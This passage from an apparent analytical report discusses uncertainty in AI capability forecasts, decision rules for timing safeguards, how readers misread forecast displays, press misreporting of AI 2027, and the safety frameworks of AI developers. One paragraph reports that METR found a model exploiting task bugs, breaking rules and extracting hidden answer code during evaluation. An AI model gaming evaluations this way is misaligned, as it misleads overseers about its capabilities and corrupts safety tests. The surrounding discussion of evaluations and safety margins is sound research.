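The lead time may be uncertain too. If one year is only the median, with an 80% range of 8 to 18 months, the chance that the frontier reaches the capability before the safeguard is ready rises from 15% to about 24%. Karnofsky's work on AI risk points out that nobody has yet found a way to make language models reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing nearly everything, and that there is no guarantee of a solution by any given date, so some lead times are likely to be very uncertain.

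### When to be ready, and how much to buy

The cost-loss table offers only two choices, to start now or not at all, but a company can also start next month. Let a be the cost of having the safeguard ready one day too early, and b the cost of having it one day too late. Moving the ready date forward by a day costs a if the crossing is still to come, and saves b if the crossing has already happened. These balance when:

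P(T ≤ ready date) = a / (a + b)

This is the newsvendor rule, named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. The best choice is a quantile of the distribution, and the costs determine which one. With a one-year lead time, the example gives these dates:

| Cost of a late day compared with an early day | Quantile | Be ready by | Start by |
|---|---|---|---|
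| 19 times | 5% | early December 2026 | early December 2025 |
| 9 times | 10% | early January 2027 | early January 2026 |
| 3 times | 25% | mid-March 2027 | mid-March 2026 |
| the same | 50% | mid-June 2027 | mid-June 2026 |
| one third | 75% | early October 2027 | early October 2026 |

Counting back from the median date is correct only for someone who loses as much from being a day early as from being a day late.

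The second row matches the cost-loss rule with a ratio of 0.1. Suppose the safeguard costs $1 million a month to maintain, and each month without it after the crossing causes $10 million of avoidable harm. Each late month then costs a net $9 million, because the company saves the upkeep. If the company starts on 5 February 2026, the safeguard will be 5.2 months early and 0.25 months late, averaged over all possible crossing dates, which costs about $7.5 million more than perfect timing. If the company waits until June, the averages are 2.3 months early and 1.6 months late, and the extra cost is about $17 million.

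The rule also works for quantities. Suppose a testing group has to commission new tasks a year in advance and must decide how long the longest task should be. If each hour too short is as bad as each hour too long, the group should choose the median level for February 2027, which is 84 hours. If each hour too short is nine times as bad, it should choose the 90% quantile, which is 206 hours. The group reads the answer from the band of levels and doesn't need a crossing date.

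Both rules become less reliable when the loss is enormous. If the avoidable loss is 1,000 times the cost, the company needs to be ready by the 0.1% quantile of the crossing date, which in the example is 22 August 2026. No forecaster has the data to tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance of such fast progress, so the date depends almost entirely on the choice of a lognormal distribution, which the forecaster may have made for convenience.

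### Decisions in stages

A company may not have to commit all the money at once. Suppose the $10 million safeguard takes six months and $2 million to design, then six months and $8 million to build, and the company can cancel construction after seeing the frontier's level in August 2026. It should build if the August level implies more than an 8% chance of a crossing by February.

To work out that chance, the company needs to know how the August level relates to the February level, which pointwise bands for the two dates don't show. In the example the doubling time never changes, so the company can calculate it from the August level. The frontier will cross by February only if the August level is above 44 hours. The company pays for the design and has a 15% chance of also paying for construction, so its expected cost is about $3 million, compared with $10 million if it commits to everything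 now.

Another forecaster could publish the same two bands but believe that early leads often fade. Suppose the correlation between the frontier's positions within the August and February bands is 0.7. The company should then build if the August level is above about 32 hours, and the chance of that is 49%. There is a 1.3% chance that the company cancels and the frontier crosses anyway. The expected cost is about $7 million. With no correlation, the August measurement would not help predict the February level, so the company would save nothing by waiting for it.

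Forecasters can make staged decisions easier by publishing a sample of whole simulated paths alongside the band. A decision maker can then pick out the paths that match the August measurement and count how many of them cross the threshold by February.

### When no distribution deserves trust

All these rules need a probability, and some critics would say that nobody has a good enough one. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works or how likely its possible states are. AI forecasting seems to fit that definition. In the AI Futures Project's simulation, one parameter controls how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. There is little data to set it, and changing it can move full automation of coding from 2028 to 2050. Critics such as Naam also dispute whether METR's chart reflects real research.

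The growth rate can also change after a forecaster has estimated it, as it did at Anthropic, where METR found that progress had nearly doubled in speed. If the doubling time in the worked example halved from 130 to 65 days in August 2026, the frontier would reach 167 hours in early January 2027 instead of mid-June. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had no confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can't check much of this, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

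Robust decision making is a method for such cases. Analysts test several plans against many possible futures, find where each one fails, and look for a plan that does tolerably well in all of them rather than the best plan under one distribution. They often compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future.

The table below applies this to the safeguard that costs $1 million a month to maintain and prevents $10 million of harm a month. Costs are in millions of dollars above the cost of perfect timing. If the crossing never happens, the company stops paying for upkeep in February 2029.

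| Start date | Doubling time 89 days | 130 days | 190 days | Never crosses | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| June 2026 | 46 | 0 | 7 | 20 | 38 |
| February 2027 | 116 | 70 | 2 | 12 | 108 |

Starting in February 2026 has the smallest maximum regret, and calculating this requires no probability estimates. It is the best plan in only one of the four futures, but its result is close to the best plan's in the other three.

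Probabilities still affect the result because analysts must choose which futures to include. If they leave out the 89-day column, the greatest regret is 12 for starting in February 2026 and 8 for starting in June, so June is the better choice. Deciding whether an 89-day doubling time is plausible enough to include requires a rough judgement of probability, which the table doesn't show. With a forecast band, others can at least see that judgement and dispute it.

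Decision makers can also combine the two approaches, because they don't need to settle on one distribution. The cost-loss rule depends only on whether the probability is above or below a threshold, and people with very different forecasts may be on the same side of it. In the worked example, with its ratio of 0.1, the answer changes from "start" to "wait" when the median doubling time exceeds about 140 days, so a disagreement over whether it is 100 or 130 days is no reason to delay the decision. Someone who believes METR's long-run figure of 196 days would put the chance of a crossing within a year below 1% and would wait. A planner who gives equal weight to the three doubling times from METR's fitting windows would put the chance at about 25% and should start.

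### Waiting for a measurement

Another response to unreliable forecasts is to promise to act when tests show that AI has reached a certain level. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes commitments under which a developer must have specified protections in place if a model has a specified "tripwire" capability, and must delay deployment or development if they aren't ready. The main example is a model that could guide a malicious amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would have to stop users from getting this advice and keep terrorists from stealing the model. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that could deserve such preparation.

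Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about timelines can still agree on such a commitment. Those who expect the capability soon will expect the commitment to require strong protections soon, while those who think the capability is decades away will expect little more than regular testing until then. Several large developers have adopted similar policies.

But protections take time to build, and the frontier keeps moving while people build them. If a developer starts work when a test detects the tripwire capability and the work takes a year, the capability will exist for a year without protection. Karnofsky's answer is a buffer, which means acting when tests suggest that the capability is near. How large the buffer should be depends on how far the frontier could move during the lead time, so the developer needs a forecast at least that long. With the growth rates from the worked example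 and a tripwire at 167 hours, the developer should start work at these levels:

| Lead time | Start level for a 50% chance of being ready | Start level for a 90% chance of being ready |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 103 hours | 82 hours |
| 6 months | 63 hours | 40 hours |
| 12 months | 24 hours | 10 hours |

With a one-year lead time and a 90% target, the developer should have started before Opus 4.6 came out. Shortening the lead time to three months raises the start level about eightfold and makes the commitment much less dependent on the forecast. Karnofsky suggests that a company could plan its staffing and security work using predictions of when its models will reach the tripwire.

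Measurements can also be too imprecise to show whether a model has passed a trigger. METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A 10-hour trigger lies inside that interval, so the test couldn't establish whether the model had passed it. And because METR's suite is unreliable above 16 hours, it couldn't have detected a crossing of 167 hours.

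Cheating by AI models can also make the result ambiguous. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs and broke task rules more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. A commitment therefore needs to specify in advance how to score cheating, or the developer and its critics may disagree about whether the trigger has been met.

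Tests can miss a capability that appears with better prompting or extra tools, and they can overstate one if the model has memorised similar problems. Testing also takes up part of the lead time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some releases. The most realistic tests of weapons advice, in which volunteers attempt laboratory work with a model's help, take longer.

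A developer whose buffer proves too short can still pause, as the commitment requires. The main loss is then the cost of holding back a product, which may be small enough to justify a later start. This works only if the developer is willing to pause and can tell when it has to. A pause also protects the public only from that developer's models, and a competitor may reach the same capability in the meantime.

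## How bands are shown and how readers understand them

A planner who has the full distribution from the worked example can calculate when to start work on a safeguard, but most decision makers see only a chart, a sentence or a newspaper report. The format can change what they decide. Here is the worked example's forecast for 5 February 2027 in seven formats.

| Format | The forecast |
|---|---|
| Interval in text | 80% chance that the time horizon is between 45 and 206 hours |
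| Quantile table | 10%: 45 hours; 50%: 84 hours; 90%: 206 hours |
| Fan chart | a median line surrounded by several nested bands, darkest near the middle |
| Cone | the outer edges of the 80% band, with one shade between them |
| Sample paths | 20 simulated curves, of which about three have passed 167 hours |
| Crossing probability | 15% chance that the frontier has reached 167 hours |
| Verbal term | the frontier is "unlikely" to have reached 167 hours |

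A company that should start work when the chance of a crossing exceeds 10% can use the crossing probability directly. It can also count sample paths, but a random set of 20 could easily contain only one crossing, which would suggest a 5% chance and lead the company to wait. The company can work out from the interval that the chance is above 10%, because the upper end, the 90% quantile, is higher than 167 hours. The word "unlikely" is too vague for this decision, because it covers everything from 0 to 33% on the scale used by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel.

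### Numbers and words

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) tested crossing probabilities on a decision much like the company's. Participants acted as managers of a road maintenance company and used forecasts of the overnight low temperature to decide whether to spend $1,000 on salting the roads. If they didn't salt and the roads froze, they paid a $6,000 penalty, so by the cost-loss rule they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17%.

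Participants salted roads more often when it was worthwhile, and less often when it wasn't, if they saw the chance of freezing rather than only a temperature. Those who saw the probability also trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only a temperature grew reluctant to act, but seeing the probability reduced this effect. Advice alone on whether to salt did not improve decisions, but combining it with the probability gave the best results.

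In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018), participants decided when to catch a bus whose arrival time was uncertain, and earned more for better decisions. Some saw a single predicted time, and others saw a quantile dotplot, which is a quantile table drawn as dots that each represent an equally likely arrival time. Participants who saw 50 dots earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, compared with 92% for those who saw a single time. Participants did nearly as well with a curve of cumulative probability over time, but worse with sentences, whose usefulness depended on which probability they gave.

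A crossing date is mathematically like a bus's arrival time, so a forecaster could plot 50 equally likely dates for crossing the 167-hour threshold as dots in the same way. Seven or eight of the dots would fall before 5 February 2027. Readers with different lead times and costs could all use the same picture, whereas the probability of crossing by a single date helps only those who care about that date.

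People can understand intervals written in text, though these are less directly useful. In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations*, Savelli and Joslyn (2013) gave some participants a single forecast temperature and others an 80% interval as well. Those with the interval were better at spotting unreliable forecasts. They also expected a narrower range of temperatures, which suggests that people who see only a single number imagine their own range and may make it too wide.

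Drawing the interval introduced a new mistake. More than a third of the people who saw it as a graphic read the upper end as the daytime high and the lower end as the night-time low, even though a key explained what the ends meant. They mistook a range of uncertainty for a forecast of two definite temperatures. A reader of an AI chart could similarly think the upper edge of a band shows the leading company and the lower edge shows its competitors.

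Verbal probability terms are easy to read, but readers interpret them inconsistently. For *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked over 10,000 people in 24 countries what probabilities sentences from IPCC reports expressed. The IPCC defines "very likely" as at least 90% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%, but people's answers were generally closer to 50% than the definitions were. Printing the numbers next to the words brought the answers closer to the definitions.

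Forecasters sometimes leave out ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, with five experiments and 5,780 participants, including one experiment on the BBC News website. A numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. Most of the figures, such as unemployment, were about the present, and people may be more forgiving of uncertainty about the future. Participants in the road-salting study trusted forecasts more when the forecasts included probabilities.

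### Cones, sample paths and fan charts

The best-known cone is the US National Hurricane Center's map of where the centre of a storm may go. The cone widens because the storm's position is harder to predict further ahead. Ruginski and colleagues (2016), in *Non-expert Interpretations of Hurricane Forecast Uncertainty Visualizations*, showed students one of five displays (three versions of the cone, a single track and a set of possible tracks) and asked how much damage the storm would do to an oil rig. Students who saw a cone tended to predict more damage later in the forecast, apparently because they took the widening cone for a growing storm. Those who saw the set of tracks predicted less damage later on.

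Sample paths can lead readers to give too much weight to individual lines. In *Effects of Ensemble and Summary Displays on Interpretations of Geospatial Uncertainty Data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) found that people expected more damage at a location when one of the drawn tracks passed through it, even though a different random sample would have put the tracks elsewhere. The equivalent mistake with an AI forecast would be to pay special attention to one simulated path because it crosses the threshold just before a planned review.

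A line down the middle of a cone can also distract readers from the rest of it. *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) describes how Hurricane Charley surprised people who had been watching the central line, which pointed towards Tampa. The hurricane came ashore well away from that line but still inside the forecast cone. A headline date for an AI capability can distract readers in the same way, and most of them never see the forecast band around it.

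The scale of the vertical axis also affects how lopsided a band looks. In the worked example, the part of the February 2027 band above the median is about three times as tall as the part below it on a linear axis in hours. On a logarithmic axis, which METR's charts often use, it is less than one and a half times as tall. A logarithmic axis makes steady exponential growth easy to see, but it also makes high outcomes look closer to the median than they are in hours.

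Fan charts show more of the distribution than a cone, since readers can see that outcomes near the middle are more probable. *Should Central Banks Communicate Uncertainty in Their Projections?* (Rholes and Petersen, 2021) tested whether this extra information helps a central bank by having participants forecast inflation in a simulated economy where their expectations influenced the result. The central bank steered those expectations better with a single projection than with a projection with bands. But a central bank often wants people to expect a particular rate of inflation, because the expectation helps to bring it about. A forecaster who wants companies to prepare for both early and late arrivals of a capability doesn't have that reason to leave out the band.

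### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England began publishing fan charts of inflation in 1996. It wanted to show how uncertain its forecasts were, and whether inflation was more likely to be above or below the central projection, without suggesting more precision than the forecasts had. In later versions, inflation should fall within the darkest band on 30 occasions out of 100 and within the whole fan on 90. The central projection was the mode. When the Bank's policymakers saw more risk on one side, they widened that side of the fan, which moved the median and the mean away from the mode.

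After inflation rose far above the Bank's forecasts in 2021 and 2022, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. In *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he recommended abolishing the fan charts. He thought their conceptual foundations were weak, the public paid them little attention, and the Bank could convey most of the same information more directly. He advised the Bank to publish alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast.

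The Bank committed to acting on the review and has since used scenarios more. In May 2025, for example, it described one path in which weak demand pulled inflation down and another in which high inflation lasted longer. Scenarios show what could push the economy off the central path and how the Bank might respond, which a fan chart can't do.

Bernanke's criticisms suggest that people may not use a band just because it is published. But scenarios without probabilities are a poor substitute for bands when a reader is applying the cost-loss rule. The company with the $10 million safeguard could read a scenario and learn that fast progress is possible, but not whether its probability is 2% or 20%. The company would also need to know which assumptions produce the fast path, so that it could notice if they started to come true. A forecaster can supply both the probabilities and the assumptions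 by publishing a few scenarios and the share of simulated paths that resembles each one.

### How the press treated AI 2027

The confusion over *AI 2027* started with its format. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that claims about the future are often too vague, so they made theirs as concrete as possible, even though this meant depicting only one of many possible futures. Their month-by-month scenario needed a definite year, and they chose 2027.

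The year 2027 sat at different points in the team members' forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was working on the scenario. The group kept 2027 because it was still his mode, the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had later medians. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that there was roughly a 20% chance of things going at least that fast. The group disclosed these differences at launch, but a reader of the main web page could easily miss them. It added a plain statement to the introduction only in November 2025, more than seven months later.

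When the group published its new simulation at the end of December 2025, newspapers reported it as a delay. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which had almost the same headline as a Guardian report, correctly described 2027 as a "most likely" guess and mentioned that some of the authors had longer timelines. But it compared 2027 with the "early 2030s" for autonomous coding and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years and the same 2034 date.

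Both newspapers quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". That remark alone showed that the comparison was wrong, since the size of a delay depends on where the forecast started. The Independent's three years was close to the real change in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, but the same comparison would have produced a much larger error if the distribution had been more lopsided.

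eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) has a headline that treats the later dates as time gained. But the AI Futures Project had attributed most of the change to better modelling, not to new evidence of slower progress. If the old model was wrong, humanity had not gained any time, because the extra years had been there all along.

In its correction, the AI Futures Project identified the faulty comparison in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. It accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new mode. Its website had also shown results with Lifland's parameters by default. The page mentioned this, but the group still changed the default to Kokotajlo's. It wrote to the contact address of each publication and reported, in a discussion of the correction, that only one replied and that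 it denied any mistake in its article.

Some coverage was more careful. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?"), told Japanese readers that the dates were representative values from a probability model and that the milestones might not arrive in those years. Readers can learn from such a warning that a date is uncertain, but they need a range to know how uncertain it is.

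In October 2026, after the error had been corrected, Voss (2026) repeated it in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, claiming that Kokotajlo had moved his median for artificial general intelligence from 2027 to 2034 that January. His median had actually moved from 2028 to December 2030. The 2034 date in the January coverage was for superintelligence, a later milestone, and came from a run with Lifland's parameters. The article mixed up the statistic, the milestone and the forecaster, and so reported a change of two and a half years as one of seven.

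The October article was also out of date. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Readers who relied on the October article would have thought that the forecasts were moving later, when they had been moving earlier for months.

The next change may cause similar trouble. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues put 2027 back into a title, with the words "After All", although the probabilities they gave were less certain than the title suggested. The blogger thezvi worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. If it doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, newspapers could report another delay, even though the group never ruled out a later date.

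### The 2050 median that depends on a condition

A median can mislead even readers who know it is a median if they miss the condition attached to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey of its LEAP panel from April and May 2026. According to one heading, most experts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100, "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". The text below the heading explains that the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and that 2050 was the median year if it did. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

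To remove the condition, multiply each conditional probability by 80%:

| Date | Chance of arrival by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The panel therefore gave roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures puts that year at about 2057, so quoting 2050 as the panel's median is about seven years too early.

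These figures are approximate because multiplying two medians does not give the median of the products. Suppose three experts give AGI an 80%, 60% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 20%, 50% and 90% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives a 16%, 30% and about 86% chance of AGI by 2050, with a median of 30%. The Institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median.

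The survey asked when more than half of the LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, rather than when it will exist. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks colleagues will take five years to agree should answer 2050. The survey also describes AGI in two ways. The main text requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour, but a footnote refers to the first year when a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. These definitions could easily give different dates.

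An earlier LEAP question showed how much such wording can matter. The Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match its "rapid" scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030, which is a share of people and not a probability of rapid progress. A footnote described a third question, about the probability that panelists would choose "rapid".

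Titotal showed with an example that the chance of rapid progress can differ a lot from the chance that the panel chooses "rapid". Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if it happened and 20% if it didn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. At least one respondent admitted misreading the question.

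The Institute corrected its wording but defended asking about the panel, arguing that such questions can be scored later, while people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. It also said the error had little effect on its main findings. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows which question the respondents thought they were answering. titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of rapid progress and adding separate questions that can be scored.

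The 2026 AGI question did ask for a probability and a year, so it avoids confusing a probability with a share of panelists. According to another heading in the same post, experts predict AI "will be able to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030", although the median expert gave this only a 50% chance. The superforecasters' median year was 2028 and the general public's was 2037.

### How far the weather and economics findings carry over

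None of the experiments described above used AI forecasts. Their evidence about how people misread displays probably applies best to AI, since a widening cone or the word "unlikely" can mislead readers on any subject. The AI cases suggest that expertise only partly protects against misreading. The Forecasting Research Institute confused a share with a probability in its own report, and science and technology journalists compared a mode with a median.

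The evidence that probabilities improve decisions is harder to apply to AI forecasts. Weather services can check their probabilities against thousands of past forecasts, and the road-salting participants made the same decision many times. AI forecasters have few comparable past cases, and a company may face a particular threshold only once. The benefit depends on the probabilities being roughly right. If a forecaster says 15% and the true chance is 3%, a company that understands the forecast perfectly will still spend $10 million that it should have kept under the cost-loss rule.

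Participants in the experiments played a manager deciding alone, for small stakes, whereas a developer's safety team has to persuade executives who may have other reasons to wait. A clear probability could make their disagreement easier to discuss, but experiments on individuals can't show whether it would change the decision.

### What a usable published forecast must state

The mistakes above all involve information that a forecaster could have put next to the headline date. A decision maker needs to know:

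- who made the forecast and when, and whether it is a person's judgement or the raw output of a model
- exactly what must happen, on which measure, and who will decide whether it has happened
- whether any single date is a mode, a median, a mean or a run with median parameters
- at least the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the crossing date, because the early quantile often matters most for safeguards
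- the chance that the event never happens or happens after the forecast ends, and any other condition, such as no deliberate slowdown
- for a band of levels, its stated probability and whether this applies to each date separately or to the whole path
- which kinds of error the band leaves out
- the previous forecast of the same milestone by the same forecaster, using the same statistic

The worked example can meet most of these requirements in a short paragraph:

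"On 5 February 2026 we forecast when the best AI model's 50% time horizon, as measured by METR, will first reach 167 hours. We give a 10% chance of this by early January 2027, 50% by mid-June 2027 and 90% by late January 2028. These figures come directly from a model. It assumes that the doubling time is constant but unknown, that the starting level is exactly 12 hours and that growth will not stop. Allowing for METR's uncertainty about the starting level would raise the chance of reaching 167 hours within a year from 15% to about 24%. This is our first forecast of this milestone."

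## What AI developers do with capability forecasts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have announced plans and decisions that depend on how fast AI improves. Some are tied to a date, some to a test result, some to a danger the developer couldn't rule out, and some to a range of future demand. The documents behind these decisions contain many dates and thresholds but no uncertainty band with a stated probability. The closest is a revenue range that Anthropic's chief executive has discussed in interviews.

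### Target dates

In autumn 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he expected AI systems that could do AI research at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028. The Information remarked on how specific these dates were.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal by its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the claim because the definition allows for human direction, but a stricter definition could have moved the date. OpenAI set the target, chose the measurements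 and decided when it had met the target, so its success is weak evidence of how well it forecasts.

OpenAI's target date for the automated researcher is still March 2028, with no range or probability. The target isn't necessarily a forecast, because a company can direct staff and computing power towards a target, or choose an ambitious date that it expects to miss. OpenAI also says that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people. Without an estimate of how long the safety work will take, nobody can count back from a date to decide when that work must start.

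Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with deadlines. These are some of the goals as of May 2026:

| Goal | Target date |
|---|---|
| Policy proposals for managing risks across the industry | 1 July 2026 |
| Systematic checks that its Claude models follow their published principles | 1 October 2026 |
| Internal attack testing that finds more weaknesses than its public bug bounty | 1 January 2027 |
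| Automated investigation of attacks that misuse its systems | 1 January 2027 |
| Central records of its AI development, which AI searches for threats | 1 January 2027 |
| Most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |

None of the deadlines has a range, but Anthropic connects them to a forecast. The company considers it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. It expects to have met most of its goals by then. Three of the deadlines fall just before that date, so Anthropic seems to be planning for an early arrival rather than a median one, which is often the right choice under the cost-loss rule. But "plausible" could mean 5% or 40%, so readers can't tell how much risk Anthropic accepts by leaving the security list until July.

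The roadmap also has an example of a timeline affecting the choice of project. In May 2026 Anthropic moved a deadline in its long-term security research from 15 May to 30 September so that it could work on the security list instead. In the same update it doubted that isolated computer networks were feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". A project that takes longer than that would be finished too late. This range bears on where Anthropic puts its staff, but it has no probability, and Anthropic said it delayed the research because the other work had a greater safety benefit.

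### Google DeepMind's 2024 forecasts

Google DeepMind has published forecasts from people outside the company. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, hacking, spreading and sustaining themselves without human help, and reasoning about themselves. They also asked professional forecasters when AI would first score highly on such tests. The median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability.

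AI hacking has advanced a great deal since then. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its Astra model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. That is harder than the hacking exercises of 2024 and suggests that an early median for hacking was reasonable, but OpenAI used different tests, so the result can't confirm this. To score the forecasts, someone would have to run the original tests on each later model and record when the scores passed the stated levels.

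Google published the first version of its safety framework in May 2024, about two months after the study. The current version doesn't mention the forecasts, so there is no public sign that they influenced how often Google tests its models or how much warning it tries to allow.

### Test intervals and safety margins

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without further protections could pose a risk of severe harm. For example, a model reaches one such level if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm. Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level. When a model passes an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response.

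The alert threshold is meant to allow for the chance that a model reaches the critical level before Google's next full assessment. To set it, Google must forecast how far capabilities could advance in that time. Google says it may test more often or move the threshold if progress is too fast for the margin between the threshold and the critical level. It does not give the size of the margin, the growth rate used to set it or the probability that it will be large enough.

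A slightly lower threshold may not give enough warning. In the earlier worked example, a developer that wanted a 90% chance of six months' warning had to act at about a quarter of the threshold level. Google describes its levels in words, so the one-quarter figure doesn't apply to them directly, but a margin on any scale has to allow for growth in the same way.

The margin also has to cover the time needed to build protections. Google says it may decide on specific protections only when a model reaches a critical level, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. An alert just before that level would then leave little time to build protections that take months.

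Anthropic no longer sets a numerical margin, but its original 2023 policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute (the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustrative growth rate of ninefold a year, which would rise to 81-fold if progress doubled in speed. The table applies these rates to a developer that tests at every fourfold increase and keeps a sixfold buffer.

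| | Ninefold growth a year | 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time between tests | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Time for a model to use up the buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Time left to act if a model passed the alert level just after a test | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

The same buffer provides half as much time when progress is twice as fast. A forecast band around the growth rate would show the chance of having too little time.

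Anthropic removed its requirement for a sixfold buffer in October 2024. In one area, its tests had not been designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic explained that its techniques couldn't give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved smoothly, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions in future. A precise number that nobody can justify would give false reassurance, but Anthropic could have replaced it with a range. It asked instead for "informal estimates" of how further progress would affect its models.

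The same revision extended one of Anthropic's test intervals from three months of improvements to a trained model to six, because frequent deadlines left too little time for thorough tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of such improvements. Anthropic set the second limit in calendar time because it had no good way to measure how much the improvements added. Under the policy, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it.

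Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has relied more on published arguments about risk and less on fixed tests. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis when certain more capable models appear between reports. These reports can show that progress has sped up, but they don't set a safety margin below any capability threshold.

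The policy's definition of its threshold for automated AI research includes a forecast. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI caused a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. To meet the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

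Anthropic hasn't published the rate it would expect without AI's help, or a range for it. The range matters because METR's interval for the recent speed-up at Anthropic, 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, runs from below a doubling to above it. METR also compared recent growth with past growth, not with what Anthropic would have expected without AI's help. Two people could accept METR's figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold.

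### Acting on what OpenAI could not rule out

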